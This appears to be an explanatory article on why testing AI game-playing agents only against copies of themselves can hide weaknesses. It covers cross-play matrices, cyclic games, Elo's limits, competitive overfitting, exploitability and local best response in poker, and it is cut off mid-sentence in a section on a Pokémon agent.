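# What testing AI agents only against copies of themselves hides

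## What is a test against a copy, and why is it used?

In self-play, an AI agent plays against or alongside copies of itself. Researchers use self-play both to train agents and to test them. In a test, they put the same agent in every role of a game, negotiation or debate and record what happens. The test takes few resources, and a copy is always available. But the result describes how the agent fares with one particular partner or opponent, and most agents eventually meet others.

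### Agents, policies and games

Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a language model negotiating a price. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose them. The rule can include chance, such as playing rock, paper or scissors with probability one third each, so two copies of an agent have the same policy even when they act differently. The *payoff*, called the reward in reinforcement learning, is the number the agent receives, which depends on the actions of all the players.

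That dependence makes it hard to say how good a policy is. The natural measure would be its average payoff against every policy anyone could play, but Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, point out that nobody can compute that average outside toy problems. Every practical test therefore uses only some of the possible opponents.

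*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) sorts games by how the players' payoffs relate. In a *zero-sum* game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as when two people play rock-paper-scissors for the last slice of cake. In a *common-payoff* game, everybody receives the same payoff. Two friends who have agreed to meet at the station without saying which entrance are in such a game, because either both succeed or both fail. *Mixed-motive* games (the textbook's broader term is general-sum) lie in between. For example, the buyer and seller of a used car both want a deal but disagree about the price. The textbook's example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each loses 1 point if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 5.

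### Training by self-play, testing by self-play

An agent can be trained by self-play without being tested that way, and vice versa. In self-play training, the agent learns from games against copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes past versions of the agent among these copies, as well as current ones. Some systems use both. According to Hernandez and colleagues, one team of agents for the video game Dota 2 played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against earlier versions. In self-play testing, the agent's policy stays fixed and the games against copies are used only to produce a score.

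Self-play training goes back to the 1950s. Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program that could play both sides of the board. It learned poorly at first, so he split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its scoring of positions after every move, while Beta kept one scoring rule for a whole game and took over Alpha's rule whenever Alpha won. In the early 1990s, TD-Gammon learned backgammon with a single neural network choosing the moves for both sides. Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) reports that a version with no built-in knowledge of good play reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero later learned Go from self-play alone, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues,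 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The new program, AlphaZero, started from random play with only the rules and reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to be both general and strong. Language models now train through self-play too. In some of the systems that *Search Self-play* (2025) reviews, one side proposes problems, the other solves them, and both improve.

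All of these researchers also evaluated their programs by means other than self-play. Samuel compared Alpha's moves with those of checkers masters in published games, and had it play people. TD-Gammon's first version lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players, and a later version lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the leading chess program, winning 28 and losing none, and won 90 of 100 against the shogi champion Elmo. Its Go match was the only one against a close relative, an earlier AlphaGo Zero, which it beat 60 to 40. That match is weaker evidence of all-round strength, because both programs had learned the game in much the same way.

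The dice in backgammon push play into a wide range of positions. Tesauro warned early on that in a game without dice, a self-trained system might explore only a narrow range and settle on "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results" there. Researchers had already found such failures in checkers and Go. Tesauro's warning was about training, but it also applies to testing, because two copies will tend to steer into the same narrow range.

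Language models, by contrast, can be tested against copies of themselves without self-play training. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes "prompted self-play", in which a controlling program, the Game Master, prompts a language model to play each role in a dialogue game such as Taboo. The model need not have trained on the game. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) puts the same language model in every seat of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. It treats mixed teams as the more realistic setting.

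The term "self-play" is also ambiguous because much of the technical literature uses it to mean only that all the agents run the same *learning algorithm*, and such agents can end up with quite different policies. Albrecht and colleagues call this algorithm self-play, and they call it policy self-play when an agent faces its own policy. A test against a copy is policy self-play. Pairing two agents trained with the same code from different random starting points already tests each agent with an unfamiliar partner.

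### The payoff matrix

Suppose a laboratory has separately trained three agents, A, B and C, for a cooperative two-player task with a joint score from 0 to 10. A *payoff matrix* records the result for every pairing. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| | with A | with B | with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | **9** | 2 | 4 |
| **B** | 2 | **8** | 5 |
| **C** | 4 | 5 | **6** |

The diagonal, in bold, holds the *self-play scores*. The other cells hold *cross-play scores*, the results when different agents play together. A laboratory that tests agents only against copies of themselves fills in just the three diagonal cells of the nine, and ranks A first and C last. Averaging each row without its diagonal cell reverses the order, with C scoring 4.5, B 3.5 and A 3. One common cause of a gap between self-play and cross-play scores is a *convention*, an arbitrary way of coordinating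 that works only with partners who share it.

In a zero-sum game, the cells would hold win rates or margins. If the seats are interchangeable, every diagonal cell averages to a tie. Results are harder to interpret when the roles are unequal. *SocialGym* (2026) tested language models in Werewolf, where a hidden minority tries to outlast the other players. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 37% of games when GPT-5-mini also played the villagers, and 89% against other models. The 37% reflects the balance of the game as well as the model's skill on each side, so it doesn't measure werewolf skill alone.

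Researchers often summarize the off-diagonal cells as one number. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) takes their plain average. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) distinguishes *intra-algorithm* cross-play, which pairs agents from independent runs of one training method, from *inter-algorithm* cross-play, which pairs agents from different methods. Which kind a paper reports matters because agents from one method may share habits that an outsider lacks.

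*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) measures how compatible two agents are by dividing their cross-play scores by their self-play scores. If J(i, j) is the score when agent i takes the first seat and agent j the second, the ratio is

[J(i, j) + J(j, i)] / [J(i, i) + J(j, j)].

For A and B in the table, the ratio is 4/17, or about 0.24. For B and C, it is 10/14, or about 0.71. The researchers cap the ratio at 1 because agents sometimes do better with a different partner than with a copy of themselves.

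Testing an agent against copies of itself does not always inflate its score. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), five independently trained driving agents did about as well with one another as with copies, which suggests that they had not learned habits that work only with copies. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) compared algorithms that keep learning while they play, and most earned less on average against copies than against other algorithms. AWESOME, an algorithm designed to reach an equilibrium in self-play, had some of the poorer self-play results, while Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, earned more against copies. We therefore can't tell from an agent's score against copies alone whether it would score higher or lower against other agents, or by how much.

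### Best response and Nash equilibrium

A matrix of three agents, or thirty, still leaves out most possible opponents. Game theory has a way to reason about the missing ones. A *best response* is the policy that scores highest against one fixed opponent: against someone who always plays rock, it is paper. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Write πᵢ for player i's policy, π₋ᵢ for everyone else's and Uᵢ for player i's expected payoff. Then

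BRᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = arg max over πᵢ of Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ), and π is a Nash equilibrium if πᵢ ∈ BRᵢ(π₋ᵢ) for every i.

In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The only equilibrium in one round of rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is for both to defect, even though both would be better off cooperating, so an equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome for the players.

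Some games have several equilibria. Albrecht and colleagues give a common-payoff game in which two players each pick A or B and receive 10 points if they match and nothing otherwise. The players are in equilibrium if they both pick A, both pick B, or both toss a coin, which earns 5 points on average. An agent that always picks A scores 10 with its copy, as does an agent that always picks B, but these two agents score 0 when paired with each other.

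In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least a certain average payoff against any opponent. A self-play test cannot show that a policy has this property, because it measures only U(π, π), the payoff when the policy plays itself. Some other policy might do far better against it. A policy's *exploitability* is how much more a best-responding opponent can gain against it than against an equilibrium policy.

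### Why researchers test against copies anyway

Researchers often test an agent against a copy of itself because no other suitable opponent exists. A newly invented game has no established players, and an agent that has surpassed every human and rival program has no outside opponent at its own level. Hernandez and colleagues note that testing on a fixed set of opponents assumes both that such opponents exist and that they beat most of the other policies anyone might play. Researchers rarely justify the second assumption formally.

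Copies are also equally strong, which makes the effect of a small change easier to detect than when one player wins every game. *Skill Issue* (2026) tested whether a language model plays games equally well in different languages by having each model play itself, with each player instructed in one of eight languages, for 400 games per direction. If the player instructed in Arabic loses more often than the one instructed in English, a difference between models can't be the reason, because both players are the same model. *SocialGym* tested its prompting methods in self-play for a similar reason, setting the model with added text against the same model without it. A copy suits these questions better than a mix of opponents, because differences between models would make the effect of the language or the added text harder to isolate.

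Testing against a copy is also easier than the alternatives. Tesauro observed that matches between programs can run to many thousands of games, while a test against human masters usually yields a few dozen, and the masters' assessments are partly subjective. *"Other-Play"* recommends cross-play as a "cheap proxy" for play with people, but even cross-play requires several separately trained agents. A team that can train only one agent can pair it only with its own copy. The number of pairings also grows with the square of the number of agents. The paper's largest grid has 12 agents and 144 pairings, 12 of which match an agent with itself.

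Finally, many real systems consist of copies. Warehouses are a standard application of multi-agent learning, and an operator who runs the same program on every robot mostly needs to know how that program works with itself. So does a company that splits a job among many instances of one language model. In these cases the self-play score measures the actual conditions of use, as long as the operator controls every agent. That isn't true of a driving agent on a public road, which it shares with human drivers and other makers' cars. Even in a warehouse, the robots aren't all copies during a software update, when some run the new version and others still run the old one.

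## Why can two copies stay level while both get worse?

In a fair zero-sum game, two copies of an agent tie on average, whether the agent plays brilliantly or terribly. This follows from what zero-sum means. Write v(a, b) for the average payoff to policy a when it plays policy b, for example a's probability of winning minus one half. Whatever a gains, b loses, so

v(a, b) = −v(b, a).

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) defines a symmetric zero-sum game by the equation v(a, b) = −v(b, a), where v(a, b) measures how well policy a does against policy b. When the same policy plays both sides, the equation becomes v(a, a) = −v(a, a), so v(a, a) must be zero. Chess doesn't quite fit the definition because White moves first, but playing every pairing twice with the colours swapped fixes that.

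An agent that always plays rock ties every game against its copy. An agent that picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability also ties with its copy on average. The first agent loses every game to an opponent that always plays paper, while no opponent can beat the second in the long run. Someone who saw only their self-play scores could not tell the two agents apart.

Training doesn't change this. The score against a copy is zero on the first day and zero on the last, so a chart of it stays flat while the agent improves, stagnates or forgets how to play. If a real test comes out uneven, the cause is either chance or a seat with a built-in advantage. (The argument needs the zero-sum condition. In a cooperative game, two copies can score anything from nothing to the maximum.)

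### Beating the previous version

An obvious remedy is to compare each new version of the agent with the one before it. The simplest form of self-play training does this too, repeatedly replacing the current policy with one that beats it. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this procedure relies on transitivity, meaning that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones.

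The assumption holds in transitive games, where every policy has a rating f and the result is the difference in ratings, v(a, b) = f(a) − f(b). If C beats B by 2 points and B beats A by 3, then C beats A by 5, because B's rating cancels out. Every win over the previous version is therefore real progress. So is every improvement against a fixed opponent, because the choice of opponent doesn't affect which policy is best. In a closely related kind of game, the difference in ratings sets the probability of winning. Self-play then has an advantage over training against one weak opponent, because an agent that already wins nearly every game against it gets almost no signal about how to improve.

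Cyclic games are at the other extreme. In these games, every policy's results average to zero over all possible opponents, so any gain against some opponents comes with an equal loss against others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Most games have both.

Their *disc game* shows what the cyclic part can do to training. Each policy is a point in a disc, which we can give a radius of 1, and the payoff to a = (a₁, a₂) against b = (b₁, b₂) is

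v(a, b) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

In the picture, a beats b if b lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from a. The best response to any policy sits on the rim of the disc, a quarter turn clockwise from that policy. Suppose training starts at (1, 0) and finds the best response every time:

| Version | Position | Against the previous version | Against version 1 | Against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | – | 0 | 0 |
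| 2 | (0, −1) | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Each version beats the one before it by the largest possible margin. But version 5 is identical to version 1, so version 4 also loses to version 1 by that margin.

Training can also make the agent strictly easier to beat. The policy at the centre of the disc, (0, 0), ties with everybody and is the game's equilibrium. Start close to it, at (0.1, 0), where no opponent can win by more than 0.1. The best response is (0, −1), which does win by 0.1, but the right opponent can beat this new policy by a full point. So the new version defeats the old one and is ten times as exploitable. Copies of either still tie. (Researchers can estimate exploitability in larger games too.)

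Biologists call this the *Red Queen effect*, in which populations must keep adapting because their rivals do. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) describes how such populations can go in cycles without accumulating improvements. The same pressure can also help by keeping a population diverse.

Cycles are easy to miss in a small sample. Someone who has only seen rock and paper will conclude that paper is the better choice. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) prove a version of this for the disc game in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. Leaving aside borderline cases, the game among the sampled players is fully cyclic if they surround the centre of the disc, and otherwise fully transitive, with a ranking from best to worst. A laboratory that compares only its last few versions could therefore find a perfect ranking in a game that has no best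 player.

### How cyclic are real games?

The disc game isn't one that people play for fun, and self-play training did produce superhuman chess and Go programs. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues offer an explanation in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020). They arrange a game's strategies by strength from bottom to top, with the width at each height showing how many cycles there are among strategies of about that strength. They propose that for games people enjoy, the shape is a spinning top. There are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone, but there are very many ways to be mediocre, and many of those beat one another in cycles.

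Part of Czarnecki and colleagues' case is a proof that very long cycles exist. It uses strategies that treat their opening moves as a code. Each strategy signals its own number, reads its opponent's, looks the pair up in a table, and then wins or deliberately loses as the table prescribes. The table can prescribe any set of results, including one that puts all the strategies in a single cycle. The number of strategies is limited only by how much the players can signal before the outcome is settled. Tic-tac-toe allows 47 such strategies, and Go allows a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Czarnecki and colleagues concede that no human is likely to play this way. The proof shows that the rules allow such cycles, but not how often training leads to one.

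Their experiments come closer to that. For most of the games they studied, they built roughly 1,000 agents from standard search programs, varying how far ahead each one looked and including some that tried to lose. They then calculated the result of every pairing and sorted the agents into layers by strength. In the real-world games, the middle layers were the largest. Next they simulated training with a population of weak agents, replacing the oldest member at each step with a new agent that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies. Above a certain size, which varied by game, almost all populations reached the strongest strategies. A population of one was enough in a purely transitive game, but no population size was enough in the disc game. The simulation was deliberately pessimistic because it always added the *weakest* agent that qualified, so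 it probably exaggerates how often ordinary self-play training gets stuck.

If the spinning-top picture is right, where an agent starts matters a lot. Programs that search ahead or begin by imitating human experts start higher up the spinning top, where there are fewer cycles. That would help explain why playing against itself worked so well for AlphaZero, which searches before every move.

Data from human players fit the picture reasonably well. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, drew on more than a billion online games and found cycles most common at middling ratings of about 1300–1700, where most players sit. They suggest that the cycles hold players back there, though the overlap alone can't establish that. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in xiangqi (Chinese chess). Bertrand and colleagues found chess almost entirely transitive in games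 between highly rated players, as expected near the tip of a spinning top. StarCraft II, a strategy video game, looked less transitive even with plenty of data.

*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) trained agents to play simulated badminton, saved 30 versions along the way, and played them against each other for 200 rallies per pairing. Later versions usually beat earlier ones, but the grid of results had patches where older styles held up well against newer ones. The grid comes from a single training run, and each cell is uncertain by about 7 percentage points, so the patches are more informative than any single result. Across five runs, agents that trained mainly against recent versions stopped improving after about 3 million steps, while those that switched to a broader pool of opponents kept improving for longer.

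Training against only the latest version can still be the better choice, however. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, agents that trained against their current selves did better than agents that trained against older versions, by 1 to 6 percentage points in every comparison. The paper's explanation is that the current version is always an opponent of suitable difficulty, while a pool of older versions offers less of a challenge.

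### What a single rating leaves out

Developers often sum up an agent's progress in an Elo rating, the system that chess federations use. Elo gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)/400)).

The Elo formula predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and equal players are each expected to score 50%, whatever their rating. We therefore can't use games between two copies to work out their rating or to detect that both have got worse.

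Elo also assumes that the game is transitive. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, note that rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating, so Elo predicts even odds between any two of them, although the winner is certain. They found a similar cycle in published results for two variants of AlphaGo and an older Go program called Zen. The variant with a value network (which estimates who is winning) beat the variant with a policy network (which suggests moves) in 70% of games. The policy variant beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value variant in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to a larger set of results that included these predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

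Ratings can depend on the schedule as well as on the players. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that whenever the true results don't fit the Elo formula, there are two schedules that give the same players different final ratings. Their proof uses matches that link the players in a chain or tree, where the Elo gap between two players is the sum of the gaps on the path between them. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 75%. If only A–B and B–C matches take place, A finishes 191 points above B and 382 above C, and the formula gives A a 90% chance of beating C, although the real chance is 25%. If only B–C and C–A matches take place, the order becomes B, C, A.

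The easiest schedule for self-play training is a chain, in which each version plays the one before it. If the agent that went round the disc followed that schedule and each version beat its predecessor 75% of the time, its Elo rating would climb by 191 points per version indefinitely, even though each version from the fifth onwards is identical to the one four versions earlier. A rising Elo curve is good evidence of progress only if versions also play much earlier versions, and preferably unrelated agents.

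Balduzzi and colleagues add that anyone can inflate an agent's rating by entering many copies of an opponent it beats. Even without cycles, Elo can rank a player above one that usually beats it. Bertrand and colleagues consider a case where the first of three players narrowly beats the other two, and the second easily beats the third. If the first wins 55% of its games against each opponent and the second wins 95% against the third, Elo puts the second player on top, because its average win rate is 70%. This is a mistake if the ranking is meant to pick the likely winner of a match between the two, but not if it is meant to pick the player who will win more games against a mixed field.

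### A collapse behind a 50% win rate

The danger has been mostly theoretical so far, but *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) describes a training run in which an agent got much worse while its self-play win rate hardly changed.

In the game, two agents, Pink and Green, move at the same time on a 10-by-10 grid and paint each tile they stand on. An agent can also spend a turn locking its current tile so the opponent can't take it. Whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. The starting positions are fair, since each side won about half of 1,000 games between two random players. Singh trained both agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Because of five implementation errors in the first attempt, after 84,000 games the agent won only 26.8% of games against an opponent that moved at random.

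With the errors fixed, Pink won 73.5% of its games against the random opponent after 8,000 training games. Singh continued the training, and by game 12,000 that win rate had fallen to 21.6%, worse than the broken version and far worse than moving at random. Over the same period, Pink's win rate against Green stayed near 50%.

Singh calls this *competitive overfitting*. Pink and Green each learn to counter what the other currently does, so both become specialists in one opponent. Skills that the other agent never tests can decay without causing either agent to lose a game. A random player's moves then lead to positions that neither agent has seen for thousands of games.

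Pink and Green were two separate networks that learned side by side, not exact copies, so their win rate could have moved away from 50%. It stayed there because they changed at about the same pace. If Pink had played an exact copy of itself, with the two swapping seats equally often, the match would have been level throughout by definition.

To fix this, Singh replaced Green with a random player in 20% of training games. Over ten runs from different random starting points, agents trained this way won an average of 77.1% of games against the random opponent, with results ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%.

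The evidence for the collapse is weaker than the evidence for the remedy, because the fall from 73.5% to 21.6% comes from one training run. Singh's statistical test compares the ten later runs with 21.6% as a fixed benchmark, but another run without random opponents might have ended at 40% or 70%. Training from the same starting point led to 93.9% with random opponents and 21.6% without, but that is still one pair of runs. The agent that collapsed had also never trained against the random player used in the test, whereas the repaired agents had practised against it in a fifth of their games. Their 77.1% shows that they kept the ability to beat a random player, but it doesn't show whether they could handle unfamiliar opponents.

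In another run, Singh left out a step that puts the network's inputs on a common scale. Pink's win rate during training climbed to between 97% and 100%, but its win rate against the random player ended at 12.6%. Singh attributes this to faster competitive overfitting. But the run was meant to differ from the repaired version only in that step, so the agent should still have played random players in a fifth of its games, and that practice evidently wasn't enough. The run also shows that a self-play win rate can look excellent, as well as level, while an agent fails against outsiders.

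The paper is wrong to describe the collapsed pair as having reached a "Nash equilibrium between two narrowly-specialised policies". Green was winning about half its games against Pink, while a random player was winning more than three quarters against Pink. Green could therefore have done much better by moving at random, which rules out an equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues write in their paper on open-ended learning that equilibrium policies in a symmetric zero-sum game "beat or tie all other agents", including random ones.

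One could still defend the claim by pointing to the training reward, which gave 0.1 points for each tile gained, 0.5 for each new lock and only 1 for winning. Both agents could score well in the same game, so the reward wasn't zero-sum, and an equilibrium under this reward could in principle include a policy that loses to a random player. Singh doesn't test this possibility. The reward also suggests a second possible reason for the collapse, since the agents may have drifted towards collecting locks at the expense of winning.

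### Practice that helps in one game and hurts in another

Playing a copy can also make an agent better against outsiders. In *PillagerBench*, Schipper, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a system called TactiCrafter in two competitive games built inside Minecraft. Each team has two characters, controlled by the language model GPT-4o. Between matches, the system updates written notes about its tactics, how the game works and what the other team seems to be doing. The model never changes, so everything the system learns is in the notes. TactiCrafter played 20 two-minute matches in a row against an identical system, and after every five matches the researchers tested one of the two teams against a set of scripted opponents. They did this three times for each of the two games.

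Practice helped TactiCrafter in Mushroom War, where teams score by harvesting mushrooms in their own area. Its average margin against the scripted opponents improved from −8 points to −1.8 after 15 games. But in Dash & Dine, where teams compete for crops to turn into meals, its margin fell from +3 to −5.2 after 20 games.

Schipper and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the opponent matters in each game. Harvesting faster is useful against anyone, whereas a plan for Dash & Dine depends on which crops the other team wants and which ones it destroys. The explanation is plausible, but another of their experiments only partly supports it. TactiCrafter played five games against one scripted opponent and then a sixth against either the same opponent or a different one. In Dash & Dine, switching opponents cut its win rate from 60% to 44%, while in Mushroom War the win rate was 33% either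 way. But switching lowered its score by similar amounts in both games, about 5 points in Dash & Dine and about 4 in Mushroom War. The samples are also small. Each test in the self-play experiment was 15 games, three against each of five scripted opponents.

The scores between the two TactiCrafter teams were a poor guide to whether either team was getting better or worse. In one series of Dash & Dine, the red team took a 26-point lead around the fifth game, partly because a blue character looked for berries in its own inventory instead of on the bushes. By the seventeenth game, the blue team was well ahead. The berry bushes were also closer to the blue team's side, so a gap between two identical teams could just reflect where they started.

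## How is an agent's worst-case weakness measured?

Scripted opponents can reveal a decline that games between copies hide, but only if one of them happens to play in a way that hurts the agent. They can also make an agent look better than it is. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward a brittle agent for exploiting those opponents' particular flaws. A stricter test measures the agent's exploitability by playing it against a best response.

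### Exploitability and NashConv

Suppose every player has settled on a policy, and one of them may now switch while the others carry on as before. The most that player i can gain by switching is

Δᵢ(π) = max over πᵢ′ of Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

*NashConv* is the sum of these gains over all n players:

NashConv(π) = Δ₁(π) + Δ₂(π) + … + Δₙ(π).

NashConv is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Many researchers calculate exploitability by dividing this sum by the number of players. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) defines exploitability as this average gain per player, but *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) uses both names for the undivided sum. Two papers can therefore report exploitability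 figures that differ by a factor of two for the same two-player policy.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the self-play score cancels out of the formula because Δ₁ subtracts player 1's payoff, Δ₂ subtracts player 2's, and one payoff is the negative of the other. If the game is also symmetric and both players use the same policy, the average gain is what a best-responding opponent wins per game.

Take an agent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Against a copy of itself it averages 0. Against opponents that always make the same choice, the results are:

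| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Paper | 1/2 | 1/4 | **+0.25** |
| Scissors | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.25 |

An opponent can't do better by mixing these choices than by playing the best one, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25 points a game. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and choosing uniformly at random has an exploitability of 0. The agent's NashConv is 0.5, because each of two copies playing each other could gain 0.25 by switching to paper.

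### Exact calculation

Rock-paper-scissors has only three replies to check. In a longer game, the value of a move depends on what both players do later, so the calculation starts at the game's possible endings and works backwards. On its own turns, the responder takes the action with the highest value. On the agent's turns, the calculation averages the values of the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one.

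In a game with hidden information, such as poker, the responder can't see the agent's cards, so it has to make the same choice whatever they are. The calculation therefore groups all the positions that look identical to the responder into an *information set* and picks one action for the whole set. It weights each hand the agent might hold by how likely the agent was to have reached this point with it.

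The calculation also has to cover every position that the responder could steer the game into, including positions that never arise between two copies of the agent. This lets it find weaknesses that self-play misses, but it also takes a lot of computation. *NashPG* (2025) uses exact calculation for two miniature poker games, the larger of which, Leduc, has only 936 information sets. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released programs for five much larger games: Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games have roughly 6 to 27 million information sets, and careful programming cut the calculation to between 30 and 90 seconds.

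Two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes, has about 10¹⁴ decision points, still few enough for a computer to examine them all. The no-limit version can have more than 10¹⁶⁰, which is too many to examine in full.

### Comparing training methods

Rudolph and colleagues used their programs to test the common belief that plain self-play training fails in games with hidden information. Researchers have built more elaborate methods to avoid the cycles described earlier. *Fictitious play* trains an agent against an average of its earlier versions, and *double oracle* trains it against an equilibrium mixture of them. *Counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR) adjusts each decision according to how much better the alternatives would have done.

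Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms over 7,000 training runs. Three were general-purpose methods, including PPO, that trained in self-play with a bonus for keeping their play random. None of the more elaborate methods outperformed them, and most were clearly more exploitable. Earlier studies may have underrated the simple methods because self-play needs a larger randomness bonus than researchers normally use when training a single agent.

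The comparison covers only five games, four of them fairly similar, and one version of each elaborate method. Training stopped after 10 million steps. It is still good evidence that self-play training *can* produce agents that are hard to exploit. Fan and Farina later improved on PPO by reducing the noise that random future moves add to its estimates of how good an action was. In three of these mid-sized games, exact exploitability was more than 15% lower than with tuned versions of the existing methods.

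In Rudolph and colleagues' experiments, the least exploitable methods also tended to win head to head. But *DeepStack* (2017) reports no discernible relationship in limit hold'em between how programs do against each other and how exploitable they are.

### Local best response in poker

For no-limit hold'em, researchers need a substitute for the full calculation. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced *local best response* (LBR), an opponent that plays real hands against the program under test. LBR can't see the program's cards, but it can look up how the program would act with any cards. It works as follows:

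1. At the start of a hand, LBR treats every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely.
2. Each time the program acts, LBR multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would have acted that way with it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.
3. On its own turn, LBR works out its chance of winning if nobody bets again, by dealing out all the possible remaining cards.
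4. For each bet it is considering, LBR calculates how often the program would fold, and its chance of winning against the hands that would stay in.
5. LBR takes the action with the highest expected value, or folds if none is above zero.

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, there is no bet to match, and LBR has a 50% chance of winning. Checking is worth 5 chips. If a bet of 10 would make the program fold 40% of the time, and LBR would win 40% of the remaining hands, betting is worth

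0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10) = 5.2,

so LBR bets. It looks only one action ahead and ignores all later betting, which makes it a fairly crude player.

Even so, LBR won more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand from each of the four programs Lisý and Bowling tested (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). A player who folds every hand loses only 750. The four were the second- and third-placed programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition and two older entrants. The top three programs in the 2016 competition had finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand of one another.

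The result depended heavily on what LBR was allowed to do. These are its winnings against three of the programs, in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1,048 | 522 | 407 |
| 56 bet sizes, in every round | 619 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds only | 5,062 | 3,763 | 3,302 |
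| Pot-sized and all-in bets, in the last two rounds only | 4,040 | 4,020 | 2,597 |

With 56 bet sizes available from the start, LBR won less from Hyperborean than when it couldn't bet at all, because it bet big before it had much information about the program's cards. The second row also makes Act1 look like the weakest of the three programs, although the best attack on each suggests it is the strongest. Slumbot had nevertheless beaten Act1 in the competition.

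Accounts differ on why the programs were so vulnerable. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes it to *translation*, the step in which a program converts an unfamiliar bet into the nearest size it has prepared for. Lisý and Bowling attribute it more to the programs' treating similar cards as identical. Their figures support this for the competition programs, since LBR could win most of what it won with bet sizes that the programs had almost certainly prepared for. Translation also matters. Another program, which distinguished all its cards but had prepared for few bet sizes, lost 2,403 per hand when LBR used other sizes.

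Fan and Farina's agent beat a 2022 version of Slumbot by an average of 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands. That is impressive for a program that doesn't search ahead, but a small win over Slumbot reveals very little about how much an opponent built to exploit the agent could win from it.

### Two level agents, one of them exploitable

A recent experiment distinguishes an even match result from worst-case strength. In *PokaiTrainer*, Yu (2026) built an agent for the official two-against-two format of competitive Pokémon, where both players choose moves simultaneously and some information is hidden. Two versions of the agent had the same neural network but different search methods. One used CFR to look for an equilibrium each turn. The other used *decoupled UCT*, in which each side separately favours the actions that have done well so far, with no guarantee of reaching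 an equilibrium.

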